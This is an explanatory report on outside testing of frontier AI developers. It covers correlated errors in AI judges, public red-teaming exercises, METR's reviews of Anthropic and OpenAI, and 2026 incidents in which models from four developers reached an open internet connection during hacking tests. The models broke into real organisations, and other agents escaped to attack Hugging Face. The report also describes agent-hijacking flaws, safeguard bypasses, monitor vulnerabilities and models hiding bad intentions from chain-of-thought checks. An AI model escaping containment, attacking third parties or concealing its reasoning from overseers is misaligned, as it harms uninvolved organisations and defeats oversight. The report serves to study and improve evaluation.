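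Each company's tests also reflected the models it knew best. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and the software handled tools in a way unfamiliar to OpenAI's models. GPT‑4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic had also designed one set of fictional scenarios around Claude's known problems. In one of its tests, OpenAI tried attacks on Claude that human red-teamers had found by working on particular OpenAI models. Claude did well, which OpenAI expected because the attacks had not been designed for it. Resisting attacks designed for another model is poor evidence that a model has no weaknesses of its own. An arm's-length tester who uses standard tools on an unfamiliar system has the same problem.

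OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. It also valued Anthropic's tests of less conventional subjects, such as whistleblowing and spiritual talk. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two companies would also agree if both had overlooked the same problems.

Claude did much of the testing and grading on Anthropic's side. A version of Claude Opus 4 that answers any request held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, including those with Claude Opus 4 itself. The scorer usually could not see which model it was judging, so it had little chance to favour Claude by name. But hiding the name doesn't correct for any mistakes about what is harmful that the scorer shares with the model being tested.

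### Shared errors among language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers | Increase if same company |
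|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% | 6.6 points |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% | 2.2 points |

These figures measure how similar two models' errors are when both err. They leave out how often both err on the same question, so they are not the correlation ρ used to calculate joint miss rates. The random baseline also treats every wrong answer as equally likely, which is rarely true. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement on a question with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to it.

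Using another company's model may help only a little. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to agreement, while a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy added more than 5. On HuggingFace, sharing a company had a larger effect than accuracy. Two Helm models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

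Shared errors matter when one model grades another. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and its judge would get 20 wrong, with 15 questions in common. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15, the judge marks those nine errors as correct. It also rejects five correct answers on the questions that only the judge gets wrong. The model's measured accuracy is then 74%, only four points above its true accuracy of 70%, even though the judge missed almost a third of the model's errors. In real data, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family.

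Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often, even if their errors are unrelated. In the simplest case, where answers are only right or wrong, the measure is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

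If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. A κ of zero means they agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracy would. The full version of κ also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

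Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers to questions with known solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained some of this, since the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one Qwen model scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

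Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, errors became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, separate teams miss the same flaws because some flaws are harder to find, but language models may also make similar errors for another reason, which Goel and colleagues did not establish.

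Adding models to a panel doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Majority voting is therefore a bad way to combine testers who are looking for flaws. If only one of the 15 models reports a dangerous answer, a person should still check it. This takes more human time because many of the lone reports will be false alarms.

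An outside evaluator who uses the developer's own model to run tests could miss the same dangers the model misses. As a tester, the model may never try an attack that it doesn't classify as dangerous. As a grader, it may pass a harmful answer for the same reason the tested model gave it. Suppose both models wrongly classify a dangerous laboratory step as routine. The tested model explains the step, the grader marks the answer safe, and the evaluator's report repeats the developer's mistake even though the evaluator never spoke to the developer.

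The evidence for this is indirect. The large studies used multiple-choice questions and mostly older models, and they did not measure whether similar models overlook the same attacks. Goel and colleagues also note that they found a correlation between similarity and scores, not a cause. Still, it is worth checking each pairing of judge and tested model against answers already known to be right, as Kim and colleagues suggest. In a joint test, people can do this by grading a sample of responses before they see the judge model's scores. Using a different model as the judge can also help, but the evaluator should measure how much its errors differ from the tested model's and not assume they differ because another company made it.

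### Public exercises and more diverse testers

People with different languages, jobs and experiences may also miss different flaws. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public exercises from late 2024 that tried to use these differences. The exercises respond to the criticism that developers' own red teams are too alike, not blinded enough, and too reliant on the developer's categories of harm.

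The first exercise, part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was open to any adult US resident and enrolled 457 people. They tried to make three language models give harmful food advice, produce faulty travel plans or reveal film and television spoilers. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held at a security conference that October, where two teams attacked office software from four providers. A third exercise, run with Singapore's government, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

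Kennedy and colleagues argue that the exercises produced useful results, but they give no count of the flaws found. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that helped run all three. Enrolment figures can't show what diversity added. To measure that, the organisers would need to have an in-house team attack the same models for the same amount of time, and then count the flaws that only the public testers found. The second exercise also selected people by their earlier scores, so if they did well, skill could explain it as easily as their range of backgrounds.

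The case for diversity is strongest where some testers lack knowledge that others have. A team that reads only English will miss an insult in Tamil however carefully it works, and giving that team more access to the developer won't help. The Singapore exercise addressed this kind of gap in knowledge, and its data was used in new tests.

At the security conference, testers worked from six categories of risk based on guidance from NIST, but they also had to judge whether those categories were useful. Similarly, an outside evaluator could test the list of known problems in a developer's briefing and report what the list leaves out.

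## What joint tests between developers and outsiders have produced

OpenAI has used outside red teamers on its major models since 2022, and other developers and evaluators have since published accounts of their joint tests. These accounts show what the outsiders found and what the developers changed, but not the problems that both sides missed.

### How OpenAI's choices steer its outside testers

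OpenAI makes several decisions before an outside expert tests a model that affect what the expert can find. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that internal staff usually decide which areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know how the model was developed. OpenAI then recruits people with suitable expertise. For GPT‑4 it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while for the image generator DALL‑E 3 it was more concerned about bias and misinformation.

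Outside experts can add to the list, and Ahmad and colleagues want them to. But someone recruited to test chemistry questions will mostly find problems with chemistry. OpenAI's internal red team may also test the model first and advise the outsiders on where to look. In the AuditBench experiment, similar guidance led an AI agent to find some hidden behaviours but miss others.

The results also depend on which version of the model testers get. With an early version that has no safeguards, they can see what the model is capable of but can't test filters that OpenAI hasn't added yet. Early versions are also harder to use, so the model may look less capable than it will be at release. A nearly finished version lets testers attack the safeguards, though it may lack some of the monitoring and enforcement that protect the public product. Only the released product has all of these protections, and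 by then users are already exposed to any flaw.

When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. At other times it specifies the areas to test and the kinds of attacker to imagine. The interface it provides also affects what testers find. A tester with programming access can run many prompts and is better placed to find rare failures, while someone using the ordinary ChatGPT window is more likely to meet the problems ordinary users meet.

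Open-ended testing of DALL‑E 3 exposed gaps in its safeguards against misinformation, sexual content and images of self-harm. Testers of GPT‑4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built protections against this. These cases show that outsiders can find flaws the developer hasn't dealt with. But Ahmad and colleagues don't report how many flaws testers found with each kind of instruction or interface, so their account is little help in choosing between them.

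OpenAI also controls what happens to a finding. Testers usually record it in a set format, often with a category and a risk level, and OpenAI then decides whether the model's answer broke a policy. If no policy covers the answer, staff must decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. OpenAI turns some of the testers' prompts into automated tests that it can rerun on later models. For DALL‑E 3, GPT‑4 generated more prompts from the testers' examples, and a classifier based on GPT‑4 checked the results. OpenAI can thus keep using the testers' work after they leave, but the automated tests may have the same gaps as the original prompts and repeat GPT‑4's mistakes about what is harmful.

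OpenAI acknowledges that early access can also give testers an advantage in their research or business, so even unpaid testers may have a reason to want another invitation.

### What the government testers found

In September 2025, the companies announced flaws serious enough that they had changed their products. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

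The demonstration combined conventional software flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent. A team that knew only software security or only AI hijacking could easily have missed the problem or thought it harmless, so the demonstration shows a practical benefit of combining different methods.

CAISI and UK AISI found several ways around the filters Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually. One attack was so general that the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

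Companies don't usually redesign a safeguard over a trivial finding, so these changes are good evidence that the outsiders contributed something. They are weaker evidence that close cooperation helped. Anthropic credits the testers' detailed access and long involvement, and UK AISI could hardly have attacked OpenAI's unreleased prototypes without OpenAI's cooperation. But neither company reported giving a second team less access for comparison. When UK AISI judged OpenAI's safeguards substantially stronger at the end, it was also judging improvements that its own attacks had prompted. A new team with different attacks might have rated them lower.

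In 2026, METR staff also spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. They spent another three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

### METR's advice on gpt-oss

METR had a narrower job on gpt-oss, advising OpenAI only on its retraining experiment. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's table of implemented recommendations adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counted one as only partly met. OpenAI accepted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's dangerous abilities, but only two of its six for additional tests.

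OpenAI had set the scope in advance. A recommendation had to improve the experiment or add a test, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. The time limit excluded even serious concerns that would have taken longer to investigate. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model.

Within those limits, METR's advice improved the evidence. METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so the ProtocolQA result could affect whether OpenAI placed a model in its "High" capability category. METR asked for more checks on the test. An earlier version had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also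 added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data, which brought the experiment closer to what a determined attacker might do.

METR had less success when it asked what results would put a model in the "High" category. OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or its reasoning for them. METR could help improve the measurements, but without seeing the thresholds it could not check whether OpenAI had changed them after seeing the results. Ahmad and colleagues had argued the year before that red teaming needs thresholds set by people outside the company.

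The agreement also required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR reports that its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed one reference comparing OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. The reference was in METR's discussion of the missing criteria, so the cut affected the only high-urgency recommendation that METR still considered unresolved.

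### Two reviews of one sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models could act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and METR reviewed it from outside the company. Both sets of reviewers endorsed the overall conclusion but criticised parts of the argument.

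The internal reviewers worked on a separate team at the company that wrote the report. METR is a separate organization, but it received a draft of the internal review soon after starting work and included it in its own evidence. The draft probably saved METR time, and METR still raised its own objections. But the two verdicts are weaker evidence than two reached independently would be.

The clearest contribution described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came from a checklist of assumptions that METR needed to make but could not easily test. METR asked Anthropic to confirm each one. Several concerned the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions and stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this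 kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report as a result.

Anthropic had all the information it needed to answer correctly the first time. METR exposed the problem without special access, because it had a reason to ask for details about an answer that Anthropic had treated as settled. METR had used a similar checklist for GPT‑5 that summer. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The Anthropic case suggests that such answers deserve less confidence until someone has checked them.

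METR tried to check Anthropic's answers to a checklist by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. This was a good design because the employees couldn't just repeat the official answers. But METR had completed only one interview when it published, and although that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, one employee can't verify all the answers.

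Working closely with Anthropic also led METR to drop a test. METR had considered running Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of examples of AI misbehaviour, but after consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided that the examples were too different from what the monitors were meant to detect. The researchers may well have been right, but if the monitors covered too narrow a range of behaviour, this advice would have kept METR from finding out.

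METR's remaining disagreement was about misbehaviour that a model doesn't reason about in writing. METR thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory have learned to act on a bad motive almost by instinct, and that Anthropic's evaluations might not reveal this. It considered this unlikely and still agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic answered many of METR's other criticisms by changing the report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. Some of the published issues were new, so more than half of the original 23 had disappeared. The public got a better report but can't see most of what was wrong with the first draft. For the later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) instead published its reviews of both the original and the revised versions and explained how the reviews differed.

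### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

If AI speeds up AI research, developers have less time to check each model before the next one arrives. Most of the evidence on whether it does is inside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and held about 15 interviews with employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

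METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR considered the uncertainty wider than this interval and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower estimate: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

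Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its system cards. As thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 in October put it at about 1.7. METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and its own 1.9 to data from newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. By METR's account, then, newer data explain the whole of that gap. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

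The September figure was a minimum, so it doesn't conflict with either later figure. The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is also small compared with the effect of METR's analytic choices.

METR's figure does not independently confirm Anthropic's, because METR used Anthropic's index and internal scores. Two Anthropic researchers also met frequently with METR's team, collected and analyzed data, and commented on the work. If the index exaggerates recent progress, both estimates will be too high. METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

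METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before the study, according to thezvi. Strong evidence may have persuaded them, but eleven weeks of close work with Anthropic's researchers may also have made the company's interpretation more convincing than it would have seemed from outside.

Readers could better judge between these explanations if they could see more of METR's evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially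 damaging and would help other developers go faster, worsening the risk METR was studying.

This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but others could still read it in confidence. thezvi suggests that Congress demand the full report. Another evaluator could also check METR's interpretation under the same confidentiality terms. A second reading would be useful because METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

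### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

Access was most useful when METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

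KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Newer data can't explain the difference between the two versions, because both date from August. The phrase "less than two" accurately described the central estimate but left out how close it was to two. An arm's-length evaluator who read only the public version could not have noticed this omission.

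In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic has tied to stronger precautions.

METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's August claim also measure different things. The 1.9 is the current rate of progress relative to the rate before October 2025, whatever the cause, while the August claim compares research with AI to research without it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, 0.72 of the extra 0.9 then comes from AI. Without it, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its earlier rate, so AI would be making it about 1.6 times as fast. The true effect is probably larger, since Anthropic's researchers were already using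 some AI in the earlier period, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it. A headline of "twice as fast" therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic's August claim was wrong.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

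### What developers removed

The published terms of METR's assessments show how much freedom it has had as an outside evaluator. For its GPT‑5 assessment, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions and wrote that none had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except those it points out.

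| METR's work | Published | What METR left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5 evaluation | August 2025 | Checklist details, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, some context on an interim report |
| gpt-oss review | October 2025 | One comparison with an earlier draft |
| Pilot sabotage report review | October 2025 | Anthropic's answers to the checklist |
| Frontier Risk Report | May 2026 | Nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted |
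| Study of research acceleration | November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The study with the most commercially valuable evidence was also the most heavily redacted. Five cases from one evaluator can't establish a rule, but this pattern will probably recur, because developers have the most to lose from publication when outsiders examine how they train their best models. An evaluator with deeper access may therefore reach better conclusions while giving the public less evidence for them.

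The pilot sabotage review offers a partial remedy. Anthropic showed METR both the full report and the redacted version, and asked it to comment publicly on whether the cuts were reasonable. METR judged that they were, and recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing information. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. Readers still had to trust METR, but they knew what kind of evidence was missing.

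### Which tests the public hears about

Developers usually decide whether a joint test happens. In early autumn 2026, METR's list of its risk assessments had 22 entries. METR marked 19 as partnerships, including its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and three as having no company involvement. Those three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Every assessment of a closed model on the list had a company's cooperation. No entry named an xAI model, although METR acknowledges that xAI has given it access to models and free use of them.

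METR refuses payment and raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees. It still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and internal data. If a developer declines to take part, METR can test the public product, but it can't compare private and public versions of a risk report.

The companies that take part in joint tests may not be typical. A developer that expects a good result has more reason to invite outsiders, and one that already takes safety seriously may have less to hide. Published results could therefore make the industry look safer than it is. But a developer may also ask for help with the area that worries it most, which could make the industry look less safe than it is.

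Selective reporting can add to the problem. Suppose developers commission ten joint tests and four produce embarrassing results. If two of those four are never published, the public sees two embarrassing results in eight tests, or 25% instead of 40%, even if no finding is altered. Readers could detect this only with a list of tests drawn up before the results were known.

Outside evaluators have published findings unwelcome to developers. METR reported that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated the acceleration, and disclosed in its gpt-oss review that OpenAI had not shared its thresholds. These two examples can't show how often other findings go unpublished, but they are evidence against the idea that developers let outsiders in only to collect endorsements.

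## Outsourced tests that went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, it emerged that several AI developers and their outside evaluator had all missed a flaw in a test environment. The evaluator was Irregular, an Israeli security company that several developers hire to test how well their models can hack. It had been running exercises that should have had no internet connection, but some of the test machines were connected, and models from four developers used the connection to break into real organisations.

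### Four developers and one test environment

Anthropic found the fault because of an unrelated incident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, grouped into three incidents, in which Claude gained access to an organisation's real systems. All three involved Irregular's environment.

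The earliest intrusion dated from April and Anthropic began its search on 23 July, so neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the fault for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't detected the intrusions either.

Irregular ran the environment, so isolating it was mainly Irregular's job. Anthropic wrote the prompt that told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic also ran the models without the filters and monitoring it uses on its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic acknowledges that running models this way is safe only if they can't get out of the environment. It says several checks could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including carefully validating every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs live, and having both companies read the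 transcripts more closely.

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). Irregular says it also notified the other affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

| Developer | When the breaches happened | How it learned of them | When it went public |
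|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Date not given | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Date not given | From Irregular, late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September, after a press report |

The developers described their own responsibility differently. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN (quoted in Willison, 2026). Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta to ask about the company's own part, including its containment, its detection of unusual activity and its process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. Google said it hadn't needed to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms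 Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do during tests, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security and containment. It also plans to write down each test's set-up and assumptions with the customer. Google says it worked with Irregular on the changes to its testing. Anthropic promised to monitor transcripts continuously and check its vendors more rigorously, while Meta said it was investigating. According to Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), Irregular's chief technology officer says the company has lost no clients and its work with the developers has grown.

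### Shared supplier, misunderstanding or plain error

The best-supported conclusion is that a shared supplier exposed several developers to one fault. Irregular says all the disclosures trace back to the same issue, and OpenAI says Irregular told it of related incidents at other developers that arose from the same environment. All four developers used the same outside evaluator, so a single mistake affected them all.

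Sharing a supplier also had an advantage, because Irregular could warn the other developers within days of Anthropic's discovery. If four separate testing firms had made the same mistake, each might have had to find it alone. The public learned more slowly. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company would not say whether other clients were affected. Irregular says it had already told Google by then. It also says it timed its post to respect its customers' disclosure processes, and The Record notes that the post gave no total number of incidents.

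The two companies also disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular attributes it to a single scenario, in which the name of a fictional company happened to match a real web domain. Irregular had checked the name but missed the domain, which was obscure. Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and the matching name explains only one of its three incidents. If Anthropic is right, a better name would not have ruled out the other two incidents. Anthropic says it plans to have METR review the incidents, which could settle the disagreement.

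Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and Irregular's plan to document each set-up suggests that the two companies had not clearly agreed on the set-up for this test. Each may have assumed that the other had verified the isolation. But Irregular runs some tests with internet access on purpose, because real attackers use the internet, so its staff may have thought that this test allowed a connection. In that case, they could have checked the machines, found them online and seen nothing wrong.

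Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has since given an explanation closer to simple error. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, he says staff did not set up the isolation controls as intended, which he blames on human error and time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The written test instructions and the companies' messages about them would show which explanation is right.

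A configuration error left the connection open, and nobody noticed for three months, probably in part because breaches were rare. Irregular says that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Ordinary monitoring tools are also little help, because they flag the simulated attacks that the test is supposed to produce. But the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so trying to reach an outside website from the test machines would probably have exposed it.

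UK AISI had a similar problem that July and noticed it much sooner. It had deliberately given models internet access during a hacking test but had not told them explicitly how they could use it. OpenAI reports that the test began on 25 July and that UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. A tester who knows that a connection is open has more reason to watch the traffic than one who believes it is closed. However, this is only one comparison, and UK AISI also had more to notice, since it identified 19 events.

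Complacency is a more plausible explanation than groupthink for these accounts. Both Anthropic and Irregular seem to have relied on a barrier without testing it thoroughly, and none of the accounts reports that anyone held back a doubt, so none shows groupthink. Confirming complacency would require evidence of what staff at both companies believed at the time.

### Tighter security and narrower access

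In August, OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers on hacking evaluations. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on their scope, and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It was also to set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and when to stop a test, as well as clearer procedures for reporting incidents.

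OpenAI says it wants to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, but these controls could restrict it. An evaluator who needs OpenAI's permission to connect a test to the internet has less control over the method, and so less of what IEEE 1012 calls managerial independence. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose realism without internet access. Bloomberg reports that UK AISI has also argued that controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to test some models. If permission is slow or hard to get, evaluators may settle for tests that underestimate what a model can do. Small evaluators would probably be affected most, because they have less money for secure infrastructure.

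There is still a good case for strict isolation, because the organisations the models broke into had never agreed to be part of a test. A developer can require isolation without choosing the evaluator's questions. But OpenAI has little security reason to hold outsiders to a stricter standard than its own staff, since its own test environment also failed in July.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident, as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

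The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the AI agents had done and why. OpenAI asked for the one on whether the benchmark's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether the company's planned repairs were adequate, so even an accurate report could not have shown whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later breach of its own systems.

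The team got considerably better evidence by returning to OpenAI. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI increased it to about 1,300. The team then took 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript behind each. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Outside evaluators can use this kind of check to test a developer's selection of evidence, although here the messages also came from OpenAI.

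To read every transcript in six days, three people would each have had to read about 70 a day, and many transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check thoroughly. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

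Wijk and colleagues found that GPT‑5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made their account too charitable. The experiments on judge models had raised a similar concern, that a model may excuse errors it would make itself. Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT‑5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they could not have covered so much material in the time without AI help.

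The investigators could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI says its own researchers could not use it either. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In this case the team could do so only with GPT‑5.6 Sol, and the agreed scope did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

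OpenAI published its own report, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, but it says their assessment informed OpenAI's analysis, so the two reports are not independent.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of their work. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

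In a footnote, they write that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. This is unusually direct evidence that evaluators who take no fee can still feel pressure to protect their access. The footnote doesn't show that they changed any finding, and readers can take the pressure into account because they disclosed it.

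## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, just over two weeks after the reports on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same day. Neither company had settled what the evaluators would see, whom they could talk to or what they could publish, and people have argued about those terms ever since.

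### From a promise to signed agreements

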